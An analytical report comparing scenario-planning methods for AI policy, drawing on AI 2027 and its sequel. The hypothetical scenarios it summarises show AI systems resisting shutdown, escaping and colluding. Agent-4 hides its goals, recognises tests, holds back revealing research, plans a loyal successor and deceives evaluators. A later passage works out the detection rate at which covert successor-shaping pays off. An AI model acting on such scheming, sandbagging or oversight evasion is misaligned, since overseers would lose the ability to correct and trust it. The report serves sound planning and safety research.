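People in a role-play may do what makes a good story, or what their friends would admire. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that at least one actor championed AI safety in almost every game, and they suspect the players' own views were sometimes the reason. Facilitators had found most groups by word of mouth among people already interested in AI risk. American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other. Most players came from Europe and the United States, and many felt more at ease in Western roles than in Chinese ones, though the facilitators doubt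 that confidence made the portrayals accurate. The players' backgrounds weaken one of the more surprising observations, that China acted fairly steadily to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because it mainly reflects Westerners' idea of China.

Bad play is harder to spot when the role is an AI. If an American plays the president badly, the other Americans at the table will say so, but nobody there has met a superintelligence, so the AI's player may well fall back on films. Boredom also pushes players towards drama, since an AI that quietly follows instructions for six hours gives its player nothing to do. The megagame essay reports that having no winners felt more scientific, but that the idea was rejected because a game should be satisfying to play.

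Instructions to players help somewhat. In the early version of Intelligence Rising, Avin and colleagues told players that about one in ten of their actions should be something they thought only 10% likely. This allows for occasional surprises. A designer could give the AI's player the same advice, along with a private goal that the AI can achieve by cooperating quietly. Afterwards, the players can discuss which moves they found plausible and which they made for dramatic effect.

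### What a handful of runs can support

Two successful sessions are weak evidence that a plan works, because a plan that lets the AI win 78% of the time would still stop it in both of two sessions about once in twenty tries. RAND's four runs and the scattered accounts of the AI Futures Project's exercise are not enough to estimate how often anything happens. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising allow only rough estimates, because the same three people ran them and compared notes.

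Supporters can fairly answer that these exercises are meant to uncover problems, not to estimate how often an outcome would occur. One session is enough to discover that no private channel to Beijing exists for such a crisis, or that a safety test is designed to detect the wrong kind of misconduct, and anyone can then check the discovery outside the game. But it is misleading to repeat "the AI won" or "the pause worked" as if it were a measurement.

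The small number of sessions does matter for a planner who wants to compare policies. The regulator has five goal profiles for the AI system and two options, with the testing rule or without it. Running each combination twenty times would take 200 sessions. With a dozen people in each six-hour session, that is 14,400 hours of people's time.

### Could a language model take the part?

Software could play 200 sessions without taking up anyone's time. The AI Futures Project has considered having language models play the other characters in an online version of its exercise, which it hopes millions of people will eventually try. But in the two best-documented trials of models in such games, the models played a state or helped human players.

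*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the first trial, held at George Mason University's National Security Institute in November 2025, in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés and other military representatives from twelve NATO countries. The simulated crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The model had written instructions that set how much weight to give Russia's various institutions and penalised moves that risked escalation.

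The model was a capable opponent. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model responded with armed coast guard ships, a protest at the United Nations, a ban on Arctic oil exports, staged film footage and underwater operations that Russia could deny. These moves split the allies between those who wanted to continue and those who feared losing the public argument.

Russia specialists, however, thought the model was too logical. It never made a direct nuclear threat or reacted out of proportion, whereas Russian leaders have used sudden, theatrical escalation to test their opponents. Wolfe attributes this partly to the penalty in the instructions, which encouraged caution, and partly to the model's training on large amounts of reasoned prose. The model also offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. Some participants felt that it kept up the same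 pressure whatever NATO did, a serious fault in a strategic actor.

The second trial involved Snow Globe, a system built by In-Q-Tel, a non-profit technology investor for American intelligence agencies. In-Q-Tel has used it with the CIA. In a game in April 2025, six people worked on a geopolitical crisis, each with an AI assistant that had a set temperament, such as "Pacifist" or "Aggressor". *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system can also simulate allies, adversaries and foreign leaders, and can play whole games without people. In the paper's tests, a small model called Mistral 7B often leaned towards negotiation even when its assigned character would not have. A larger model, GPT-3.5, did this less. A planner who changes the model may therefore change the character without meaning to.

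The models in both trials are now well behind the best available, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes about gas exports. The instructions would still affect how newer models behave, and a more capable model might follow an escalation penalty even more closely.

Although a language model is itself an AI system, telling it to play a misaligned AI shows how it writes such a character, not necessarily how it would behave. Its portrayal draws on the same films and forum posts that human players know, and its developers have trained it to behave well, which could make its villains either tame or theatrical. To learn how a model itself behaves when its interests differ from its overseers', researchers have to put it in that position without asking it to play a role, as the experiments on OpenAI's o3 tried to do. The results could then guide whoever plays the AI, whether a person or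 a model.

It would also be hard to tell whether the model was playing the part well. Wolfe warns that validating the simulated Russia was hard, even with four outside specialists and decades of Russian conduct to compare it with. Planners checking a simulated future AI system would have only some recent incidents and laboratory results, mostly from less capable models.

Language models are more promising for searching than for judging. The regulator could have them play all 200 sessions, changing only the goal profile and the testing rule, and pick out the few in which the rule made matters worse. People could then replay those sessions, with one of them playing the AI, and see whether they are fooled in the same way.

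## What do step-by-step written scenarios add?

The writer of a storyline describes one period, works out what each party would do next given what it wants and knows, and revises earlier periods that turn out not to make sense. Players in a tabletop exercise cannot go back in this way, for example to replace a bad treaty with a different one. A storyline also specifies the order of events, which a table of compatible values leaves out.

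### How the AI 2027 team worked

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) followed an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to the arrival of superhuman AI in late 2027. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The first ending they reached was a catastrophe, so they returned to a decision late in the story and wrote a second branch in which people stay in control.

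Unlike most scenario planners, Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy, which takes more than choosing the most likely event at each step. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland gives the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who always picks the more likely option will never include the event, even though it has a 52% chance (1 − 0.97²⁴) of happening at least once in two years. Lifland thinks their scenario probably has too few such surprises.

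### What Agent-4 wants, knows and can do

The AI Futures Project could not deduce what an AI system would want, so for *AI 2027* it listed hypotheses and picked the one that seemed most likely. In the scenario, models built by the developer OpenBrain depart from its intentions in stages. Agent-2 is mostly aligned but tends to flatter people. Agent-3 cares more about looking good to its overseers than about doing good work, though it does not plot against them. Agent-4 arrives in September 2027 and is better than every human at AI research. It wants to keep doing that research, gain knowledge and influence, and stay in operation. It acquired these aims because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could check its honesty only in a few areas.

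The scenario treats the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 as a single actor because together they try to preserve themselves, much as a company does. Individual copies are switched off all the time in their work and do not mind it.

Agent-4 knows that its aims differ from OpenBrain's, and it can usually recognise a test. It also expects to design the next model, Agent-5. Trying to escape would risk a position that improves every month, and if it stopped working, people would notice and retrain it. So it does most of its work well, holds back research that might expose it, and plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself.

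Wack's team reasoned about Iran in the same way, except that Agent-4's aims are a guess. Lifland gives that guess a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

### One vote, two endings

OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but no proof. In October 2027 someone leaks their memo to the press. A committee of officials and company leaders must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, while the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

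In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four for caution. OpenBrain cuts the private channel between Agent-4's copies and questions them separately, and they contradict one another because they can no longer agree on a story. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which speeds up research 20-fold instead of 70-fold. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its reasoning. By Lifland's account, OpenBrain's later systems turn out to be aligned, although a lead of a few months gives the company little time to make sure.

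In the race ending, Agent-4 builds successors that share its goals. Governments hand them more and more authority, because any country that held back would fall behind. The systems wait until they can survive without people, then kill almost everyone in 2030.

Both endings include a very similar treaty between the United States and China, with AI systems on both sides. In the race ending, both countries' systems are misaligned, while in the slowdown ending only China's are. A planner watching for a treaty as a sign of safety would therefore see one in both futures.

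Lifland says the team also tried to write an ending with a longer slowdown, in case two or three months were not enough to solve alignment. They could not find realistic political steps that led there. This may be the most useful thing they learned, because it helps governments see what to work on, although writers who knew more about diplomacy might have found such steps.

The slowdown ending also has a weak point. Agent-4 schemes for weeks to keep its position and then does nothing when people come to switch it off.

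### When the AI system resists

Steven Veld addresses this problem in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). He makes two main changes to AI 2027. OpenBrain now has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. He keeps the same dates so that the two stories are easier to compare.

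| AI system | Developer | Alignment | What it wants | What becomes of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | OpenBrain | Misaligned, and working against its developer | Resources for long-term aims of its own | Gets 25% of space |
| Deep-1, later Deep-2 | DeepCent | Misaligned, and hiding it | Resources for different aims of its own | Gets 50% of space |
| Elara-3 | Elaris Labs | Mostly aligned | To serve the United States and its allies, and to avoid deaths | Gets Earth and 25% of space |
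| Neuro-2 | NeuroMorph | Misaligned, but not plotting | Whatever its training rewarded, such as fast software | Withdrawn after four hospital patients die |

Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover it, so it looks for an ally early. A copy of it reaches China, where Deep-1 agrees to cooperate. Each would betray the other if it could seize power alone, so they make themselves dependent on each other. Meanwhile, the US government orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to examine one another. Agent-4 confuses the results, but the White House thinks Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and has it shut down.

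Surviving copies of Agent-4 then offer their services to dozens of governments that fear American dominance. The United States threatens these governments with sanctions and offers them computing power and access to Elara-3 as an alternative, but more than a dozen countries choose Agent-4. By December, Iran has attacked an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China are hinting at nuclear war.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 now have to choose between fighting and bargaining. They estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and that chance will shrink as Elara-3 improves. When the United States responds to the attack with restraint, they offer Elara-3 a deal in which they leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe.

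For the two misaligned systems, the deal is clearly better than war. If they value space in proportion to how much they get, fighting is worth a tenth of it to them and the deal is worth three-quarters. Elara-3's choice depends more on its values. Suppose it also thinks it would win a war nine times out of ten. If it valued space in the same way, it would fight, because 90% is more than 25%. But suppose Earth and all of space are worth 100 to it, and Earth and a quarter of space are worth 95. War is then worth at most 90, even before Elara-3 counts the dead, so it accepts the deal. The other two know it dislikes risk and bloodshed, and they ask for more than their strength would justify.

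The bargain is possible here because Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little about Earth. If either had wanted the planet's minerals, there would have been much less to trade. RAND's AGI Coup gave planners no aims to reason from in this way.

Any of the three systems might later become strong enough to break its promises, so they design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. Elara-3 tells the White House about the division of space, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments only about a public arms-control treaty. The authoritarian ones, including China's, later fall, after their own AI advisers have given them up in the negotiations.

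People do much better in this story than in the race ending, but the rival companies may not be the reason. Veld also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, that the American government is somewhat more competent and that AI systems are more persuasive. Even without these other assumptions, separating the effects of the two main changes would take four storylines: one with both rivals and resistance, one with only rivals, one with only resistance and one with neither.

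Rival companies could plausibly help or harm. If three companies each had an independent 50% chance (an invented figure) of building an aligned system, the chance of at least one aligned system would be 87.5%, and so would the chance of at least one misaligned system. Veld considers the overall effect uncertain.

Kokotajlo finds the story a bit too fast and too optimistic, but says that similar things happen quite often in the group's exercises. Veld admits following the branch in which the deal holds partly because it was easier to model than a world war. After other endings ran into problems, the story also ended much like AI 2027's slowdown. The similarity is weak evidence that real events would go this way, since Veld worked with the AI 2027 team and borrowed Consensus-1 from their story.

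### Writing what happens after a policy

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that anyone proposing a policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. After each event, the writer has to ask what happens next and check again whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that no party has a reason to act differently. The analyst of a cross-impact balance doesn't have to repeat this check after each change.

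One of the group's examples, a law that makes AI companies liable for harm, might prevent some risky releases early on. But it does little to change the choice OpenBrain faces by September 2027 in AI 2027, when it can either keep using a system it distrusts or stop and lose its lead to DeepCent.

The group also found a fault in its own plan, which called for the United States and China to agree to a pause. It realised that each country would look for ways to cheat and that much of the technology for detecting cheating did not exist, so it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group's recommendations, published in July 2026, included a "verified slowdown" by the two countries.

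The regulator's sixty-day testing rule runs into trouble as soon as someone writes it into AI 2027. The rule applies before a company releases a model, but OpenBrain has no plans to release Agent-4 and simply puts it to work inside the company. (In the story, OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, and it avoids doing so by counting only deployment outside the company.)

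If the regulator closed this gap by banning internal use until testing ends, OpenBrain would lose two months, its whole lead over DeepCent, and would have a strong reason to look for another gap. It could deny that any of its models is new because it retrains them almost continuously, and Agent-4 would willingly help write that argument.

The regulator could instead let the company use the model during testing. But OpenBrain is now making a year's worth of ordinary progress in algorithms every week. If that pace lasted, the testers' report would be more than eight years' worth of progress out of date when they finished it. The regulator found none of these problems when it scored the rule cell by cell in its matrix. It now knows that the rule has to cover internal use, define what counts as a new model and apply in some form to foreign competitors.

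Leaders do not always follow their incentives, and one reader of the essay objected that some act out of ego or whim. The group accepts that parties may fail to act in their own interest, but wants the writer to explain why. It also says that a plausible success story does not justify a policy by itself, just as a blueprint does not win a building contract by itself. For a modest policy, the writer can look for a story in which the policy matters, then ask how likely that story is and how much they had to contrive events to produce it.

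### The price of detail

Every detail added to a story makes the whole story less likely, because the probabilities multiply. Take 15% for Agent-4's aims, the middle of Lifland's range. Suppose, with invented figures, that China then has a 50% chance of stealing a leading model, that an insider has a 40% chance of leaking the evidence after that, and that the committee is equally likely to vote either way. The chance of all four is

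0.15 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 1.5%

Lifland replies that vague claims are more likely to be true but give people less to argue with, and that whatever happens will also be full of unlikely details. The team tried to choose the most likely option on the big questions, such as whether the systems would be misaligned and how involved governments would get.

This is a fair defence as long as planners don't confuse the story with the broader danger it illustrates. Suppose three other sets of aims, each also 15% likely, would lead an AI system to make its successor loyal to itself. The chance of that behaviour would then be 60%, four times the chance of Agent-4's aims. But someone has to work through those other cases before claiming this. A system that put users' welfare first, for example, might itself have reported the problem to the regulator. The group concedes that a story does not show which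 details its writers are sure of or which ones the outcome depends on.

Vivid stories can also seem more likely than they are. The group's essay mentions the simulation heuristic, the tendency to rate events as more probable when they are easy to imagine. The writer Scott Alexander rewrote AI 2027 to make it more engaging, and Lifland hoped that a story would feel more real to readers than an abstract argument. These same qualities may lead readers to overestimate the scenario's probability. Brookings (2020) warns of a related bias, anchoring, in which a first estimate shapes all later ones, and considers it more likely when planners use a single scenario.

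The AI 2027 team wrote two endings partly so that readers would not think them too certain of disaster. This helps only a little, because both endings share everything up to October 2027, including a single leading company and a misaligned Agent-4.

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, covers a wider range. It combines six uncertainties into five contrasting stories. The stories deliberately leave out any action by the British government so that officials can test policies against them. Officials then have to work out for themselves how companies and AI systems would respond to a policy, the step that the AI Futures Project wants people to write down.

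The AI Futures Project calls anchoring perhaps the biggest risk of its method and says that policies should also work in many other plausible worlds. It has offered prizes for alternative scenarios. AI 2027 took more than a year to write, so no group will produce many scenarios of that length, but according to the essay, even a one-page scenario is better than nothing. The regulator could write five one-page scenarios, one for each goal profile, all starting on the day the sixty-day rule takes effect.

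### How the dates have moved

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved their median for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had.

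The estimates then started to move earlier again, even though Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the story. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The largest change came in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They calculate that this puts AI's contribution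 five months ahead of the story.

The scenario's dates are a separate claim from its account of how the AI systems behave. Veld expects much the same struggle if superhuman AI arrives in 2030 or 2035, because the story depends more on how quickly AI systems improve once they take over the research than on when they arrive. Neither the delays of 2025 nor the return to 2027 is much evidence for or against the account of what Agent-4 would do, since METR measured the speed of research, not any system's goals. But the new dates matter to a regulator planning for 2032, whose storyline would now have to begin in 2027.

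## Which method suits which planning question, and how good is the evidence?

A regulator that has to start its scenarios in 2027 has little time for methods that don't work, but researchers have properly tested only a few of the available methods. The best evidence is about role-playing, and it comes from conflicts between people.

### Can role-players predict what opponents will do?

In 1999 the New Zealand government split up its electricity generator, and executives at a competitor, Contact Energy, acted out how managers of the new companies would trade. The executives ignored the results because they differed so much from what they had expected. One of Contact's managers later said that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

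Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compares three ways to predict what the parties to a real conflict will decide. Some students read a disguised description of the conflict and guessed. Game theorists read the same material and used whatever approach they liked. Other students took the roles of the parties, met and negotiated, and Green counted each group's decision as its forecast. Everyone chose from the same short list of possible decisions. Across six conflicts, the guesses were right 28% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the role-players 64%.

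In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) dropped one of the original six conflicts and added three of kinds that game theorists preferred. The table shows how often each group was right.

| Conflict | Random choice | Students guessing | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
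| American football players seek a share of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| A manufacturer tries to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Managers disagree about buying new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
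| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The most common role-play result was right in seven of the eight conflicts. More experienced game theorists did no better than less experienced ones. These results were unexpected. The 77 academics, students and practitioners Green asked beforehand typically thought game theorists would do best, with 50% right.

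In the conflict that Green dropped, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products, and nobody played the customers. The game theorists were right 84% of the time and the role-players 76%. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, argued that including such a case had made the game theorists look better. One case proves little, but it fits the idea that role-playing helps most when the other side can respond.

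Green and J. Scott Armstrong also tested the common advice to put yourself in the other party's shoes. In *Role Thinking*, 27 naval postgraduates who thought carefully about each party's position in nine conflicts were right 31% of the time, and 103 students who did the same were right 33% of the time. Random choice would have scored 28%, while groups that acted out the same conflicts scored 60%. This is a problem for most scenario methods, because an analyst who scores an actor's objectives or writes its next move in a storyline is doing what the naval postgraduates did.

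The studies have limits. Only 21 of the 558 game theorists Green first approached supplied forecasts. There is no sign that they built formal models, so the results are better evidence about game theorists than about game theory. Green also wrote most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts had ended, when he could more easily tell what to include. Much of the evidence comes from two researchers who work together and reuse some of the same data.

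### Would this work for an AI system?

The students did well even though they did not closely resemble the football club owners and military governments they played. But they presumably had much in common with them, such as a wish to save face and a dislike of losing. An AI system whose goal is successors with its own dispositions may share none of this. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, advised choosing role-players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent, but nobody knows how to do that for a future AI system.

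A tabletop exercise about AI therefore probably predicts the behavior of governments and companies better than that of the AI system. Running more sessions would not correct this. A majority of eleven groups would be right about 75% of the time if each group had an independent 60% chance of picking the right one of two outcomes, but their agreement would be very weak evidence if they all shared the same wrong idea of the system's goals.

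Researchers could test how well role-players predict an AI's behaviour by giving them the situation from the o3 experiment, in which a model had promised not to use a tool that it needed, and seeing whether they predict how often it broke its promise. Documented incidents that the players do not recognise would provide more cases. A good score would not prove that people can play a superintelligence, but a score no better than chance would be a strong reason to stop treating the AI player's moves as forecasts.

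### Do scenarios improve judgement?

Experiments on scenarios mostly measure whether people change their minds, which is easier to observe than whether they make better decisions. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) studied three workshops in which American transport agencies considered roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. Participants judged each investment before seeing any scenario, after working through one, and after seeing them all.

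In the first two workshops, the experts changed 55% and 69% of their judgements, though their average confidence in the second barely changed (from 81.1% to 81.4%). Among earlier studies with students, one found that confidence fell and another that it rose. In the third workshop, the share of recommendations for the least flexible way of investing fell from 65% to 50%. There was no control group, so some of these changes may have come from a day's discussion with well-informed colleagues.

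The experts' views also shifted to suit the scenario they had just read. When they changed their view of an investment, they became more favourable 63% of the time if it was useful in that scenario, and less favourable 69% of the time if it was wasteful. An official who reads only about a scheming AI system may therefore come to favour testing, and one who reads only about obedient systems may turn against it, although neither has learned which scenario is more likely.

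Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, ran an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning made them less sensitive to how a choice was worded and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. According to Phadnis and colleagues, however, the students rated that quality themselves. As late as 2023, Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso believed their study, *The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design*, was the first to measure the effect of scenarios on decision quality in technology development.

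In the strongest test, which used real events, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training, or neither (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Each training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possibilities and use decision trees, while probability training taught them to check how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

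Scenario training and probability training both improved forecasts. On the scale that Mellers and colleagues used, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Among people working alone, forecasts made in a question's first week averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Over the whole year, people with probability training did significantly better than those with scenario training. But the questions stayed open for only about three months on average, so the result is weak evidence about planning for 2040 or finding a policy that works in several futures.

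### How wide should the ranges be?

Any of the methods can go wrong at the start if planners choose too narrow a range for how fast AI will improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

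| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the FrontierMath mathematics test (Todd's forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
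| AI solves a mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | Apparently in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most, but doubling it to get a "fast" value would have given 64%, which was still far too low. Planners should therefore include at least one value that assumes faster progress than most of their experts find plausible.

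It also helps to set the range on the growth rate instead of the level. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every six months, it will be 16 times as long after two years. If it doubles every eight months, it will be 8 times as long, and if it doubles every four months, 64 times. A modest disagreement about the rate therefore produces an eightfold difference in the result, while a range of 16 plus or minus a quarter would cover only 12 to 20.

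These misses do not justify making every variable more extreme. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on total output and employment by now, so planners need separate ranges for what AI can do and how much the economy has changed. The misses also aren't independent, since most come from one unexpectedly fast trend, which could slow down. Todd's scores concern ability and money, so they give no reason to widen or narrow a range for how often AI systems hide their goals.

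AI systems can now supply some of the estimates. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin far too small to be significant. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a human team costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. But to compare policies, planners need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else does, and Alexander lists these as a remaining challenge.

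### One question, six methods

Suppose a government is considering a "successor rule" that bars any company from letting an AI system help train its next model until an independent tester has examined that system. The working hours below are rough estimates for people who already know the subject.

Six officials could draw a two-by-two matrix in a day, which is about 50 hours of work in total. One axis would be whether AI systems share their developers' goals, and the other whether testers can detect hidden goals. The rule clearly prevents harm in only one cell, where systems have other goals and testers can find them. In the two cells with shared goals, it mostly causes delay. In the fourth cell, where systems have other goals and testers can't find them, the systems pass and everyone trusts them more than before. The matrix leaves out what those goals are and whether companies would move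 their training abroad.

For a morphological table, the officials could list five goal profiles, four jobs the system might do in training (writing code, choosing data, grading the new model or designing the whole process), three levels of access for testers, whether the tests work, and whether foreign rivals follow the same rule. That makes 240 combinations and 99 pairs of options to check, which would take six people two days, or about 100 person-hours. The table would show that the government has to decide whether grading counts as helping to train, a question the matrix misses. A system whose only goal is high marks on its current task has no plans for its successor, but if it grades the new model, it could still reward its own bad habits. The table does not show how anyone would respond to that decision.

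A cross-impact balance could show whether the rule would last. If the rule slows domestic companies, foreign ones may catch up, which would strengthen demands for exemptions, and each exemption would make the next one harder to refuse. An analysis using six descriptors with three states each requires 270 scores. Five experts spending four minutes on each score would need 90 hours in total, and preparation and checking might bring that to 150. The analysis would not account for an AI system that behaves well until it gets its exemption.

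MACTOR, the French method for mapping actors, would cost about as much as the New Zealand health study if the government interviewed as many people. It would show that testers depend on the company for access to the system, so the company could weaken the rule without openly opposing it. But it would not reveal whether the AI system's apparent support for testing was genuine.

A small game could add something here for perhaps 40 more hours. Suppose that secretly shaping its successor is worth 10 to the system, and that getting caught costs it 30. If *q* is the chance of getting caught, it will try when

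10 × (1 − *q*) > 30 × *q*

which means when *q* is below 25%. Tests that catch one attempt in five would not deter it, while tests that catch one in three would. The threshold is only as good as the guesses of 10 and 30.

Players in a tabletop exercise can make moves that nobody had to think of in advance. For example, the player acting for the AI system might offer to help the overworked testers, and the company's player might describe the next model as an update. A six-hour session for twelve people takes 72 person-hours, and writing the situation might take another 40, based on Green's estimate for describing a conflict. One session covers only one goal profile and one set of players. If the government only wants to know how companies and other countries would respond, short role-plays need much less expert time. Green estimates about 50 hours of it for ten role-plays with students in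 the roles, including the time to write the description.

Writing five one-page storylines, one for each goal profile, would take about 80 hours, at two days each. The writers would have to say when the test happens. For example, if the system writes the training code in March, the testers examine it in May and the training run starts in June, the system has complied with a badly worded rule but already done the work the rule was meant to control. The stories would leave out any order of events the writers did not consider.

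### Comparing the methods

The table rates the methods as a planner would normally use them, assuming that someone plays the AI system in the exercise.

| | Matrix | Morphological table | Cross-impact balance | MACTOR | Tabletop exercise | Storyline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Represents goals | Weak | Strong | Weak | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Lets the AI respond to the plan | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak | Strong | Partial |
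| Handles concealment | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Handles shifting power | Weak | Weak | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Covers the range of futures | Partial | Strong | Partial | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Others can repeat it | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Easy to explain | Strong | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial | Strong |
| Approximate hours | 50 | 100 | 150 | 150 | 110, then 70 per extra session | 80 |

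A morphological table can list as many goal profiles as the staff can think of, while game players and scenario writers can pursue one profile in detail. MACTOR records what a party supports and how strongly, but only for one profile per run. A matrix reduces goals to the two ends of an axis, and a cross-impact balance records what a party does but not its goals.

*Response.* Only the exercise includes a participant whose job is to react to the plan. A storyline gets a partial rating because its writer has to imagine the reaction, and *Role Thinking* gives reason to doubt that people do this well. In a cross-impact balance, the AI system's behavior changes with its surroundings but never anticipates them. The other three methods describe a position, which someone has to update by hand after each move.

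An exercise can represent an AI system that conceals its goals, because the other players really don't know what it wants. The writer of a scenario does know, but can record what each party believes at each date. A morphological table can include whether goals are visible, and a cross-impact balance can score seen and unseen conduct differently, but neither represents a mistaken belief. MACTOR assumes that the scores are true. In a matrix, a system that hides its goals looks the same as one that really has its developer's goals.

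Power can shift during a game or narrative scenario, as players and characters gain or lose computers, allies and legal authority. MACTOR measures influence in more detail than any of the other methods, but only at a single date. A cross-impact balance can show control passing from one party to another, but not how long that takes. A matrix or morphological table shows only a single point in time.

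The methods differ in the range of futures they cover. A morphological table excludes only contradictory combinations, while a cross-impact balance can also exclude a short-lived disaster. A matrix gets some breadth from its four contrasting cells. The remaining methods follow one case at a time.

The methods differ in how easily others can repeat them. Anyone can recheck a morphological table or a cross-impact matrix if its makers publish their reasons. Another team can reuse the axes of a scenario matrix but will write different stories. MACTOR's calculations can be repeated, but the interviews behind them are often confidential. In games and written scenarios, a second group of players or a second writer may produce quite different results from the same instructions.

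A minister can understand a four-cell scenario matrix or a one-page story in minutes. People who take part in an exercise understand it well, but those who hear about it later need an account of the rules and the facilitator's rulings. A morphological table is easy to read one row at a time but hard to take in as a whole. Few people outside the project will follow the sums in a cross-impact balance or MACTOR's many diagrams.

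A planner seldom needs all seven qualities at once, so the total of a method's ratings is a poor guide to whether it suits a particular question. A matrix is suited to finding out what a group has overlooked, and a morphological table to working out which cases a rule must cover. A cross-impact balance is worth the effort when the question is whether a policy would survive political pressure, while MACTOR suits a planner looking for allies. An exercise is the best choice when the answer depends on how an opponent reacts, and a storyline is best when it depends on the order of events.

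Avin (2024) reviews fiction, expert surveys, trend data, workshops and games in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, and likewise concludes that "no tool is strictly better than all other tools". He finds that the methods with the deepest analysis tend to cover few questions and exclude many people, while more inclusive ones usually sacrifice depth or are expensive. He judges tools by the skills they need and the people they include, not by whether they treat AI as an actor, so his agreement is fairly independent.

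Avin's main recommendation is less independent of the evidence on exercises, because it led directly to Intelligence Rising. He thought realistic role-plays informed by data were getting too little attention. When the original survey appeared in January 2019, he knew of no participatory workshops on the long-term future of AI. By 2020, Avin and colleagues had tested their game at more than 30 events. The gap he identified has therefore narrowed, though participants still rarely play the AI system.

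### A workable sequence

Morphological tables are good for finding cases but poor for showing reactions, and exercises are the reverse. The government could therefore first use its table of 240 combinations to choose cases, then run exercises on them.

After removing contradictions, the staff would ask of each remaining group of combinations whether the AI system's response could change the verdict on the successor rule. For a system that shares its developer's goals and only writes code, it probably couldn't, and an ordinary estimate of the delay is enough. The staff might keep three cases:

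- The system wants high marks and grades the new model.
- The system wants successors like itself, chooses the training data, and faces testers who see only its answers.
- The system has the same aim and the same job, but testers may also examine its internal activity.

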